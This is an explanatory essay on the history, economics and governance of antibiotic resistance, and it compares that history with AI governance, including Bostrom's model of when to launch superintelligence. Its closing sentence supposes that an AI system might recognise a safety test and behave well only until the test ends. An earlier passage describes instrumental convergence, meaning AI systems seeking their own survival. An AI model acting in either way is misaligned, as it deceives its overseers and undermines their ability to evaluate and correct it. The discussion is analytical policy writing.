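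Akhila Kosaraju, who heads a company that designs antibiotics with artificial intelligence (AI), writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a new medicine can take more than ten years to develop and often costs over a billion dollars. All but one of the small companies that had won US approval for a new antibiotic since 2017 had gone bankrupt, closed or been sold by 2024. Achaogen, for example, won approval for plazomicin in June 2018, sold less than $1 million worth that year and filed for bankruptcy the following April. Kosaraju stands to gain from better payment for antibiotics, but these failures are a matter of record. Scientific difficulty cannot explain them, because the drugs had passed their trials.

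Kosaraju also wrote that none of these companies' drugs belonged to a new class. In 2025, however, the FDA approved two drugs from new classes, gepotidacin for urinary infections and zoliflodacin for gonorrhoea. The non-profit Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP) ran the main trial of zoliflodacin.

### A shared resource

Each course of an antibiotic gives resistant bacteria a small advantage, and almost all the harm falls on other people. Suppose one course does $5 of harm in total by making the drug slightly less reliable for ten million people. The patient bears far less than a cent of that. If the patient has a cold and gets $1 worth of reassurance from the drug, taking it makes sense for the patient but leaves society $4 worse off. A farmer is in much the same position, and so is a company that wants to sell as much as it can before its patent expires.

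Economists compare antibiotics to a commons, such as a fishing ground that every boat may use and no single owner has reason to protect. The comparison explains overuse well but misleads about restraint. A fishing crew that stays in port loses income, whereas a patient with sepsis who gets no antibiotic may die within days. In the illustration, a patient with bacterial pneumonia gains far more than $5, so the harm to others is no reason to refuse treatment. The political scientist Isaac Weldon and colleagues add that the usual model assumes nobody can be kept from using the resource. Many people cannot get antibiotics, however, and rules based on the model could make that worse.

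Singer and colleagues (October 2026), in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, combined data on more than 30 million bacterial samples from 114 countries with estimates of how much of each kind of antibiotic people in those countries took. They estimate that if the world cut antibiotic use by 10%, resistance would kill about 38,000 fewer people a year. That is only 0.50% of all deaths from bacterial disease, and 0.34% in sub-Saharan Africa. The cut would do more harm than good if it also left some patients without drugs they needed and so raised bacterial deaths by more than half a percent.

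Comparisons between countries cannot prove that lower use would reduce resistance by this amount, and poor countries supplied little of the data. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of keeping a drug effective for later decades. The estimate is a good reason not to cut antibiotic use indiscriminately, but only a weak argument against stopping prescriptions that do nothing for the patient.

### How many people resistance kills

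The most complete estimates come from *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024), which counts deaths in two ways. Deaths *associated with* resistance are those that would not have happened if patients with resistant infections had had no infection. Deaths *attributable to* resistance are those that would not have happened if the same patients had had infections that the drugs could treat, so only this second figure measures the deaths that resistance itself adds.

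| Deaths worldwide | Attributable to resistance | Associated with resistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All bacteria, 2021 | 1.14 million | 4.71 million |
| MRSA, 1990 | 57,200 | 261,000 |
| MRSA, 2021 | 130,000 | 550,000 |
| Gram-negative bacteria resistant to carbapenems, 1990 | 127,000 | 619,000 |
| Gram-negative bacteria resistant to carbapenems, 2021 | 216,000 | 1.03 million |
| All bacteria, forecast for 2050 | 1.91 million | 8.22 million |

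Carbapenems are powerful relatives of penicillin that hospitals try to keep for severe infections.

The two totals for 2021 are related through the extra danger of a resistant infection. If it is R times as likely to kill as a treatable one, then:

attributable deaths = associated deaths × (1 − 1/R)

The totals imply that R averages about 1.3. Roughly three-quarters of the people who died with a resistant infection would therefore have died even if the usual drugs had worked, because they were already very ill or received care too late. Writers who say that resistance "contributed to" 4.7 million deaths count these people too.

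The researchers based these figures on estimates of how many people died with sepsis, which infections and bacteria were responsible, what share of those bacteria were resistant, and how much resistance raised the risk of death. They used statistical models to fill gaps in the data, including for countries that had none. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries and found that resistance caused a much larger share of deaths from severe hospital infections than such models had estimated. The true global total could therefore be higher, though hospital patients with severe infections are not typical of all people with infections.

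Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over. With vaccines, cleaner water and better care, fewer young children caught or died of infections of any kind. The number of older people grew, and they are more vulnerable to sepsis. An earlier study had put attributable deaths at 1.27 million in 2019. Infections other than COVID-19 became less common during the pandemic, so the lower figure for 2021 does not show that resistance is receding.

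Shetty (2026), in *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050*, reports that the WHO was still using the 2021 figures in November 2026. The 39 million deaths in the title are a total for about 25 years. That is far below the best-known earlier forecast, in which a British government review projected 10 million deaths a year by 2050. Other researchers had criticised that forecast.

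Naghavi and colleagues also compared two ways of saving lives between 2025 and 2050. New drugs against Gram-negative bacteria would prevent 11.1 million deaths from resistance, while better care for severe infections and wider access to antibiotics would prevent 92.0 million deaths. The second figure is more than twice the number of deaths expected from resistance, so existing drugs could cure most of the people saved. New antibiotics are still needed, but timely treatment with existing ones would help more people in the near future.

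The CDC now estimates that antimicrobial resistance threats cause 9.7 million infections and 50,800 deaths a year in the United States, according to IDSA Reporter's *CDC estimates 9.7 million infections annually from AMR threats* (2026). The CDC's lists of these threats have included fungi as well as bacteria, so its figures are not directly comparable with the global ones.

### What the surveillance data show

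The WHO's newest surveillance report, from October 2025, covers more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections in 104 countries, according to Gavi's *Common bacterial infections becoming increasingly untreatable, WHO warns*. The Pan American Health Organization's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) reports that about one infection in six was resistant in 2023, including one in three in South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean, one in five in Africa and one in seven in the Americas. It also reports that more than 40% of *E. coli* and 55% of *Klebsiella pneumoniae* resisted third-generation cephalosporins, the usual first treatment for serious infections with these bacteria.

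A resistant infection here means one that a particular drug fails to treat, though another drug may still work. The regional differences are also uncertain. Where laboratories are scarce, doctors tend to send samples only from the sickest patients or from those for whom a first drug did not work, which makes resistance look more common than it is. Almost half of countries reported nothing for 2023, and about half of those that did report lacked reliable systems.

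European records are better, and the results are mixed. EU countries aimed to reduce infections with carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella* by 5% between 2019 and 2030, but by 2025 these infections had risen by 72%, according to Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026). Infections with cephalosporin-resistant *E. coli* were supposed to fall by 10% and rose by more than 16%. But bloodstream infections with resistant *Acinetobacter*, another hospital bacterium, have almost halved since 2021, when the pandemic had filled intensive care wards.

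### Restricting antibiotics on farms and in hospitals

After the Swann report, British farmers could still get medical antibiotics from vets. Later bans on growth promoters in other countries had clearer results. In 1995 Denmark banned avoparcin, a growth promoter in the same drug family as vancomycin, which doctors needed for resistant infections. Danish researchers tested *Enterococcus faecium*, a gut bacterium, from chickens and found that the share resistant to this family fell from 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. In pigs, the bacteria carried resistance to avoparcin and to tylosin, an unrelated growth promoter, on one plasmid, so the resistant share hardly fell until farmers also gave up tylosin.

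China's experience was similar. Doctors in other countries had returned to colistin, an old drug that can damage the kidneys, because it still killed bacteria that resisted carbapenems. Chinese farmers used it, but Chinese hospitals did not yet. In 2015 Chinese researchers reported a colistin resistance gene on a plasmid, in both pigs and patients. China banned colistin as a growth promoter in 2017. Within about two years, colistin-resistant *E. coli* fell from 34% to 5% in samples from pigs. The share of healthy people carrying bacteria with the gene fell from 14% in 2016 to 6% in 2019.

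These are before-and-after comparisons, but in both countries the fall was large and closely followed the ban. In Danish pigs, the fall came only after farmers stopped using the second drug, which makes coincidence less likely. In 2017, American farmers had to stop using medically important antibiotics to make animals grow faster, and sales of these drugs for livestock fell by about a third that year.

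Hospitals have adopted stewardship programmes, which limit antibiotic use to keep the drugs effective. For example, a specialist may have to approve certain drugs, or a pharmacist may review each prescription after two or three days. A 2017 review of pooled trials by the Cochrane Collaboration found that these programmes shortened treatment by about two days on average with no increase in deaths, so patients had evidently been taking many doses that did not help them.

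It is harder to show that stewardship reduces resistance, but there is good evidence from Oxfordshire. *Clostridioides difficile* is a gut bacterium that multiplies when antibiotics kill its competitors, and it can cause fatal diarrhoea. After 2006, English hospitals sharply reduced their use of fluoroquinolone antibiotics and also improved hygiene. Fluoroquinolone-resistant strains fell from about two-thirds of cases in 2006 to about 3% in early 2013, but the number of cases caused by susceptible strains hardly changed. Better hygiene should have reduced cases of both kinds, so the restriction on fluoroquinolones probably caused most of the decline in resistant cases.

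Preventing the spread of bacteria also worked, as Gillespie had argued in Bristol in 1958. England made hospitals report every MRSA bloodstream infection and in 2004 set a target of halving the number. The yearly total fell from about 7,700 in 2003–04 to fewer than 1,000 ten years later.

### Paying companies without rewarding sales

A company that is paid for each dose has a reason to sell as many as it can, while doctors want to use as few as possible. A subscription removes this conflict because the government pays a fixed yearly fee, however much of the drug patients need.

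Britain announced a pilot payment scheme for antibiotics in 2019 and in 2022 began paying up to £10 million a year each for two drugs, cefiderocol and ceftazidime–avibactam. It made the scheme permanent in 2024, with payments of up to £20 million a year per drug. Because both pilot drugs were already on the market, the pilot showed that the health service could run such contracts but did not show that they lead to new drugs.

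At the highest rate, Britain would pay £200 million for a drug over ten years, much less than the billion dollars or more it may cost to develop one. Britain accounts for only about 7% of the combined economies of the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies. If the other members paid in proportion, the total would be more than £2 billion, which would make many antibiotics worth developing. But each country can leave the others to pay, since a new drug will exist for all of them once someone has financed it.

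The United States is the largest missing contributor. The PASTEUR Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2020 and still under consideration in 2024, would have the government sign subscription contracts worth between $750 million and $3 billion per drug. Subscriptions alone do not help poorer countries, where a company may have no reason to register a drug that few hospitals can afford.

### Antibiotics designed with AI

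AI has made it quicker to find chemicals that kill bacteria, but the candidates announced in 2025 had been tested only in the laboratory and in animals. In August 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported two compounds designed by a generative model, NG1 against gonorrhoea and DN1 against MRSA, and both worked in infected mice. A University of Pennsylvania group used AI to search the proteins of archaea, which are single-celled organisms, and made 80 short protein fragments. Most killed bacteria in a dish, and one of the three tested in mice worked about as well as an established drug. Researchers at McMaster University in Canada found enterololin, which also cured mice, by ordinary screening and used AI to predict how it works. In an overview published by GARDP (2026) in May, Kosaraju mentions no human trial of an antibiotic found with AI. She puts the chance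 of approval at about one in ten even for compounds that enter human trials. Her company expects AI to shorten the work before safety testing from 4.5 years to 2.5 and to save up to about $7 million per drug, less than 1% of a billion-dollar development cost. AI would help much more if it could pick compounds that are more likely to succeed in patients, but there is too little good data on properties such as toxicity for it to do this reliably, and it does not make an approved antibiotic easier to sell.

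### Why international rules have been weak

Experts and international bodies have published at least 248 reports on resistance since 1945, but governments have never made a binding agreement to limit antibiotic use. The historians Claas Kirchhelle and Scott Podolsky partly blame the way international health law developed. From the nineteenth century, governments agreed to report and contain particular diseases such as cholera and plague. The 1951 rules covered six diseases, and later versions covered only three. A 2005 revision extended the rules to other emergencies but still relied on countries being able to identify and respond to a threat.

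Resistance involves many species of bacteria, including harmless ones, and genes that pass between them. It also comes from using drugs that people need. Nobody knows how far use would have to fall to stop resistance from growing. Nor does anyone know how to divide the cuts between doctors and farmers, or between rich countries that have used antibiotics heavily for decades and poor ones that still lack them. Kirchhelle and Podolsky propose learning from agreements on climate and biodiversity, which protect shared natural systems for future generations. But climate negotiators can aim for a temperature limit, while resistance has no comparable number, so the hardest part of the problem would remain.

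Weldon and colleagues count seven overlapping sets of international rules that affect resistance, including those for trade, farming and health emergencies, and list 18 ways in which the rules do not match the problem. Under the emergency rules, for instance, the world is either in a crisis or not, while resistance builds up over decades. Trade rules rely on patents to reward invention, which works badly for a drug that doctors are trying not to use. A WHO emergency declaration over a resistant bacterium would not change how the other sets of rules operate. Weldon and colleagues recommend institutions that regularly review and adjust their policies, as countries do with their pledges under the Paris climate agreement.

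Weldon and colleagues drew up the list using their own judgement, and they accept that others might draw up a different one. They have not shown that better-matched institutions reduce resistance. They take their principles from biodiversity agreements, which they admit have had disappointing results in some areas. Denmark and China reduced resistance on farms through national law, without a treaty.

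In 2015 the WHO's member states adopted a global action plan that called for each country to write a national plan. By 2026, 173 countries had one, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% of countries reported both having the money for their plan and fully implementing it (WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026)). Governments report on themselves, so the true share may be lower.

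The UN General Assembly's political declaration of September 2024 set a target of cutting deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% by 2030, from the 2019 figure of 4.95 million. Because the target uses associated deaths, countries could meet it, and save lives, by preventing infections or treating sepsis better, even if resistance kept spreading. An early draft called for cutting antimicrobial use in farming by 30%, but the final text promises only a meaningful reduction.

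The declaration also called for an independent scientific panel to be set up in 2025. The four international organisations responsible for health, food, animal health and the environment launched it in Abuja on 7 December 2026 (allAfrica, *Nigeria*, 2026). Its main purpose is to "facilitate the generation and use of multisectoral, scientific evidence" (quoted in Global Strategy Lab, *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!*, 2026). The panel can advise governments on policy and spending but cannot require them to act.

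## What the episode suggests for governing other technologies, including AI

Antibiotics and artificial intelligence (AI) both spread quickly, and in both cases scientists who understood the technology gave early warnings. Stewart compared the first efforts against antibiotic resistance with efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Rules that suit a medicine may not suit a technology that every industry uses, so the value of antibiotics as a precedent depends partly on how widely they were used outside medicine.

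### Are antibiotics a general-purpose technology?

In the 1990s the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed three criteria for a general-purpose technology: it should spread to most sectors of the economy, keep improving (which lowers costs for its users), and make other things easier to invent. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) gives steam engines, electricity, semiconductors, the internet, the factory system and chemical engineering as examples, but not antibiotics.

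Doctors, dentists, vets and farmers took up antibiotics within about ten years, but the drugs did not spread to most other sectors. A bank or a steelworks gained little from them except healthier workers, whereas electricity changed how both operated.

Antibiotics improved very quickly at first. According to figures in NDHI's *Medical Innovation*, a history of penicillin, the drug's price fell at least 200-fold between 1943 and 1949. Companies then introduced drugs that patients could swallow and that worked against more kinds of bacteria. After the mid-1960s, new classes of antibiotic became rare, and the existing drugs were losing their effect. Each course of an antibiotic slightly favours the bacteria that resist it, whereas using a computer chip does not make other people's chips less reliable. None of the standard examples of a general-purpose technology becomes less effective through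 use in this way.

Antibiotics also made other things easier to invent. One Health Trust (2010) credits them with helping kidney and heart transplantation expand, because doctors could prevent infections in the wound and in patients with suppressed immune systems. *Penicillin: the medicine with the greatest impact on therapeutic outcomes* (Kardos and Demain, 2011) attributes part of the drug's importance to the methods in microbiology and chemical engineering that came out of its production. Molecular biologists also found a use for resistance. They attach a resistance gene to the DNA they want to put into bacteria, then add the antibiotic to kill the cells that have not taken up the DNA.

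Antibiotics are a general-purpose technology within medicine and livestock farming, but not in the economy as a whole. AI comes much closer to being one, since the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a patient's questions. Antibiotics are therefore easier to govern. Only about 20 American companies made penicillin during the Second World War, and afterwards most patients in Britain and America could get it only through a doctor. Governments still lost much of their control over the drugs once farmers found a use for them. A regulator of AI would have to deal with many more kinds of user from the start.

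### When people foresee a harm but do not prevent it

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict what millions of them would do to the air. That pollution is now well known, but so many other things depend on cars that changing them is difficult. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups with an interest in keeping a technology as it is will obstruct later attempts to control it.

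Penicillin fits the early part of this dilemma poorly, because enough was known to justify control while control was still easy to impose. Fleming gave his warning about resistance within a year of the drug reaching American pharmacies. Britain restricted sales in 1947, when that meant little more than replacing a wartime order with a permanent law.

According to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), Collingridge thought people could avoid a technology's harms only if they knew about the harm and could change the technology to prevent it. Britain largely met both conditions in 1947, yet a year later more than half of the staphylococci at one London hospital were resistant.

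The two conditions were not sufficient. Experts foresaw resistance but expected careless customers to cause most of it, so the law did not affect how hospitals used the drug. Doctors who could have prescribed less also had little reason to, because a prescription helped their own patients and most of the harm fell on other people later. A regulator who foresees a harm must also know whose behaviour will cause it and give those people a reason to change.

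Chloramphenicol shows how long a known harm can continue. Its use collapsed only in the late 1960s, some 17 years after doctors first reported the blood disease it caused. The rarity of the disease and salesmen's reassurances explain the delay better than dependence on the drug does, since most patients who took it could have had another antibiotic or none.

Antibiotics in animal feed come closest to Collingridge's pattern. When Parliament allowed them in 1953, scientists did not know that bacteria could pass resistance genes to other species. They knew this by the time of the Swann report in 1969, but by then farmers relied on the drugs and vets earned money from selling them. Control can still be quick at this stage. Bans on growth promoters reduced resistance in Danish chickens and Chinese pigs within a few years.

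Collingridge doubted that anyone could predict a new technology's effects well enough to control it in advance. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can find a mistake quickly and undo it, both at little cost. Genus and Stirling point out that he also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, so that they would not depend on any one.

Croy objects that this flexibility costs money. To decide how much to spend on it, a government has to estimate how serious its mistakes might be, which requires some of the prediction Collingridge thought impossible. Croy argues that most technologies are partly predictable, and that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct.

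The feed decision supports Croy. In 1953, Barnett Stross made a rough prediction that resistant bacteria might thrive in pigs and reach people. That was enough to justify regular tests and a review date, even though he did not know that genes could move between species.

### Stewart's comparison with AI risk

Stewart took his five points of comparison from Katja Grace's 2015 study of Leo Szilard, a physicist who tried to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. The table lists Stewart's finding on each point.

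| Point of comparison | Antibiotic resistance in the 1940s | Compared with AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Warnings came at least 20 years before the problem became urgent | Similar warning time so far, but resistance grew gradually |
| Novelty | Doctors were not used to a drug whose misuse harmed other people | AI risk is more novel, because no superhuman intelligence has ever existed |
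| Scientific concern | Scientists agreed on the problem but did little research on it | Concern about AI is weaker |
| Complexity of prediction | Fleming had to get several fairly easy predictions right | Predictions about AI are harder and rest on less established theory |
| Feedback | Fast in the laboratory, slow for public policy | Resistance offered better feedback, though much depends on how fast AI develops |

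The 20 years of warning depend on Stewart's choice of the late 1960s as the point when resistance became urgent. He accepts that the date is debatable, but chose it because discovery was slowing, resistant strains had spread outside hospitals, and journalists and researchers were paying more attention. For hospital patients, resistance was already urgent in the 1950s, and doctors had seen resistant infections in 1942, three years before Fleming's lecture. The warning therefore came either decades early or slightly late, depending on where the harm occurred. The same could be true of AI, which may cause serious harm in one field long before others.

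Fleming predicted that penicillin would become plentiful, that patients would be able to take it without a doctor, that many would take too little, and that resistant strains would spread if people misused it. Stewart shows that he had good grounds for each prediction. In June 1945, for instance, Fleming said that the public would demand penicillin they could swallow and would doubtless get it, and several researchers were already working on an oral form. A study from the same year found that staphylococci became resistant faster when the population was more genetically varied, which was evidence for natural selection.

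Fleming correctly predicted antibiotic resistance but was mostly wrong about how it would arise. Governments usually write rules for the way experts expect a danger to arise, so AI rules can miss the main source of a danger even when experts are right that it exists.

### How concerned are AI experts?

Stewart's claim that scientists worried more about antibiotic resistance than AI experts do about AI is uncertain. He cites a 2022 survey in which 18% of machine-learning experts said that the alignment problem (the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend) was not real or not important, which means that most did not dismiss it. No similar survey of bacteriologists from the 1940s seems to exist, so he had to judge their views from what a few of them wrote.

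Later surveys found that concern was common but far from unanimous. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In 2025 Severin Field reported that 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Field's sample was small, and experts who care about the subject may have been more willing to answer.

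The disagreement over AI resembles the one over penicillin in some ways. By the late 1940s most experts accepted that resistance was real, but they disagreed about how bad it would become. They could test their views by growing staphylococci in penicillin for a few weeks. AI researchers can experiment on existing systems, but it is much less clear how well the results apply to more capable ones.

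### What lessons does Stewart draw?

Stewart offers his lessons only as conclusions a reader might reasonably draw. One is that famous scientists can sometimes persuade governments to act. Bevan named Fleming first among the experts he had consulted on the Penicillin Bill, and other speakers mentioned him with great respect. Fleming's influence probably helped, but his fame gave the mistaken part of his warning as much weight as the rest.

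He also concludes that governments can pass new kinds of law to prevent a harm that is still mostly in the future. The 1947 Act is good evidence for this. He finds a similar motive in the United States, where in 1953 an FDA official listed resistant strains among the dangers of taking penicillin without supervision. But the official also listed wrong doses and allergy, and the 1951 American prescription law concerned danger to the person taking the drug, so resistance was at most one reason among several.

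Early success can also fade. An unexpected discovery can change the problem, as when researchers found in 1949 that antibiotics made livestock grow faster. Financial pressure can then lead the same governments to increase a risk they recently restricted. Stewart adds that serious research may not begin until a danger is close, even when experts agree about the danger. The evidence for this is weaker, because several hospitals were already studying resistance in the 1950s.

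He thinks slow feedback was good enough for governments to avoid the worst outcome. Britain took 16 years to restrict the feeds it had allowed in 1953, and most antibiotics still worked by then. But new drugs were arriving for most of those years and protected patients from the consequences of slow policy, so the episode does not show that slow feedback would be good enough without them.

### Bostrom's risky operation

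Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. Superintelligence might likewise kill everyone, or it might cure most diseases and ageing. Critics of AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is misleading because a person who refuses to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

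His simplest calculation considers only the people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Building it immediately would then raise life expectancy if:

(1 − risk that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

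The more useful question is when to operate. Consider a patient who faces a 20% risk of dying in surgery today but only 18% in a year, because surgery is improving. The patient's chance of surviving both the wait and the operation is:

survival = (1 − risk of dying from the disease while waiting) × (1 − risk of dying in surgery)

| Choice | Disease kills 5% a year | Disease kills 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
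| Operate now | 80% | 80% |
| Wait a year | 95% × 82% = 77.9% | 99% × 82% = 81.2% |

Waiting is worse for the patient with the more dangerous disease and better for the other. With these surgical risks, the two choices are equally good when the disease kills about 2.4% of patients a year. Bostrom assumes a rate of 2.5% a year for humanity as a whole, so a small change in either number could change whether waiting is better.

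His fuller model lets the risk of catastrophe fall by a fixed percentage every year. Rearranging his solution gives the level of risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile:

risk at the best launch date = (death rate now − death rate afterwards) ÷ (death rate now + rate at which the risk falls)

If the risk is already below this level, the model recommends launching immediately. The table applies his formula to two starting risks.

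| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 54% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 25% | 8% | 3.3 years | 6.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom also finds that people should wait longer if they care less about the distant future or value extra centuries less than their next few decades.

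### When to pause, and what a test is worth

Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they release it widely, because researchers could then study the real system instead of weaker ones. He therefore favours developing AI quickly and pausing near the end of development, often for months or a few years. This advice depends on his guess about when safety research will be most productive, and nobody has yet been able to test that guess.

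He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early and nothing went wrong, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to less careful countries or to the military. Computing power could build up during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast afterward. The pause might also never end. He sees fewer of these problems if only the leading developer slows down, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leader is only a few months ahead.

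Britain made the mistake of permitting antibiotics in animal feed without setting a review date, and the permission lasted until 1971. Like a ban, a permission can easily remain in force after the reasons for it no longer apply, so a time limit is useful for both.

In another version of the model, developers test the system repeatedly. Bostrom assumes that the chance of failing a test equals the system's true risk, so a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass four times out of five. Even such weak tests help, because developers can launch earlier after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. But he stresses that tests have value only if the people in charge act on the results. Upjohn, for example, kept selling Panalba despite poor results in its own trials.

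### Where the safety of surgery came from

In the illustration, surgery becomes safer while the patient waits, but the waiting does not cause the improvement. Historically, surgery seems to have improved mainly through practice and separate inventions, which have different implications for a pause.

Practice made some operations much safer. The death rate in John B. Murphy's appendix operations fell sharply as he gained experience, although his later patients may also have been less ill. Later patients benefited from what he had learned on earlier ones, and he could not have learned it if every patient had waited. Developers of superintelligence may not be able to learn from failures in this way, because on Bostrom's assumptions a single failure could kill everyone. They would have to learn from weaker systems or from a powerful one that they keep confined.

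Practitioners can also repeat a mistake for years. Surgeons kept giving preventive antibiotics too late until John Burke's experiment on guinea pigs showed why the timing mattered. This supports Bostrom's emphasis on controlled study, but Burke's experiment put no patients at risk and did not require surgeons to stop operating.

Many other gains came from people who were not trying to improve surgery. Domagk was testing dyes at a chemical company, and Fleming found his mould by accident. No one in 1930 could have told a patient with an infected lung when a drug would be available. Some inventions removed the need for an operation. In the early 1940s, some tuberculosis patients avoided thoracoplasty, which removed ribs to collapse the diseased lung. Those who survived could later take streptomycin and isoniazid instead.

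Bostrom similarly allows that if ordinary medicine could slow ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence. Critics complain that he treats this as a side case without estimating how likely it is. The complaint is fair, because a patient deciding on dangerous surgery would ask whether a drug might soon be available.

It is also unrealistic to assume that surgery gets safer at a steady yearly rate. In Buffalo in early 1935, 45% of patients with a burst appendix and widespread infection died. At American military hospitals in 1992, the death rate for burst appendixes was below 0.4%. At face value, that is a fall of about 8% a year over 57 years. But the two groups of patients differed, and much of the improvement probably came soon after the new drugs arrived. A patient deciding in 1934 would have had no reason to expect that improvement. A pause in AI development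 is similarly hard to plan if safety depends on discoveries that nobody can schedule, and it will help only if the research that might produce them continues.

### Consent and future generations

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but nobody can ask each of eight billion people to consent to superintelligence. Critics argue that Bostrom's calculation leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a planner decide when to operate. He replied that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that in his paper he considers the consequences of each choice without addressing who should choose.

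That answers the charge that the calculation ignores consent, but the surgical analogy still fails on this point. A patient can refuse an operation, but a person who objects to superintelligence would face the same risk as everyone else. People's interests also conflict in the model, because someone who is old or very ill has more reason to accept an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old does. An average over both does not show that either would agree.

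A larger problem is that if everyone died, there would be no future generations, whereas the children and grandchildren of a patient who dies in surgery live on. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. His critics call this a poor basis for public decisions, since most people care about what happens after their death. They also say that the paper too often states its conclusions as if they did not depend on this assumption.

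He replied that the paper's subtitle states the limit and that he does not consider this view complete or necessarily correct. He thinks it deserves study as one part of a broader moral view. He has examined the interests of future people in earlier papers. He also argues that governments spend far more on living citizens than on people who may exist in the distant future.

The paper leaves out concern for future generations. Studying one part of a moral question at a time is reasonable, but this omission has a very large effect on the answer. One critic changed the model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, this would move the best launch date from 8 months to nearly 11 years from now and reduce the risk of extinction from 19% to about 6%. Because even modest concern for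 future people can change the date so much, the paper gives little support for a particular timetable. Bostrom says that it does not imply support for any specific policy.

### The limits of the comparison

People remember antibiotics because they worked. One great success cannot show how often promising technologies turn out well, or how much risk to accept from the next one. Stewart also chose a case in which an early warning came true. To find out how far governments should trust such warnings, researchers would also have to study false alarms and harms that nobody predicted, such as the birth defects caused by thalidomide.

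Resistance also grew more slowly than the benefits of antibiotics. When penicillin failed, a doctor in the 1950s could usually try another drug, and a hospital could learn from one outbreak before the next. Governments made serious mistakes but had decades to correct some of them. Antibiotics are therefore a better guide to AI harms that build up gradually and mostly fall on other people than to the sudden catastrophe that concerns Bostrom, which may leave nobody to correct the mistake.

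Bacteria overcame penicillin and methicillin through selection alone, without planning, so a threat can defeat a safeguard without intending to. But a staphylococcus does not behave differently because a bacteriologist is testing it, so Mary Barber could rely on her laboratory results when she counted resistant strains. An AI system that can plan might recognise a safety test and behave well only until it ends.
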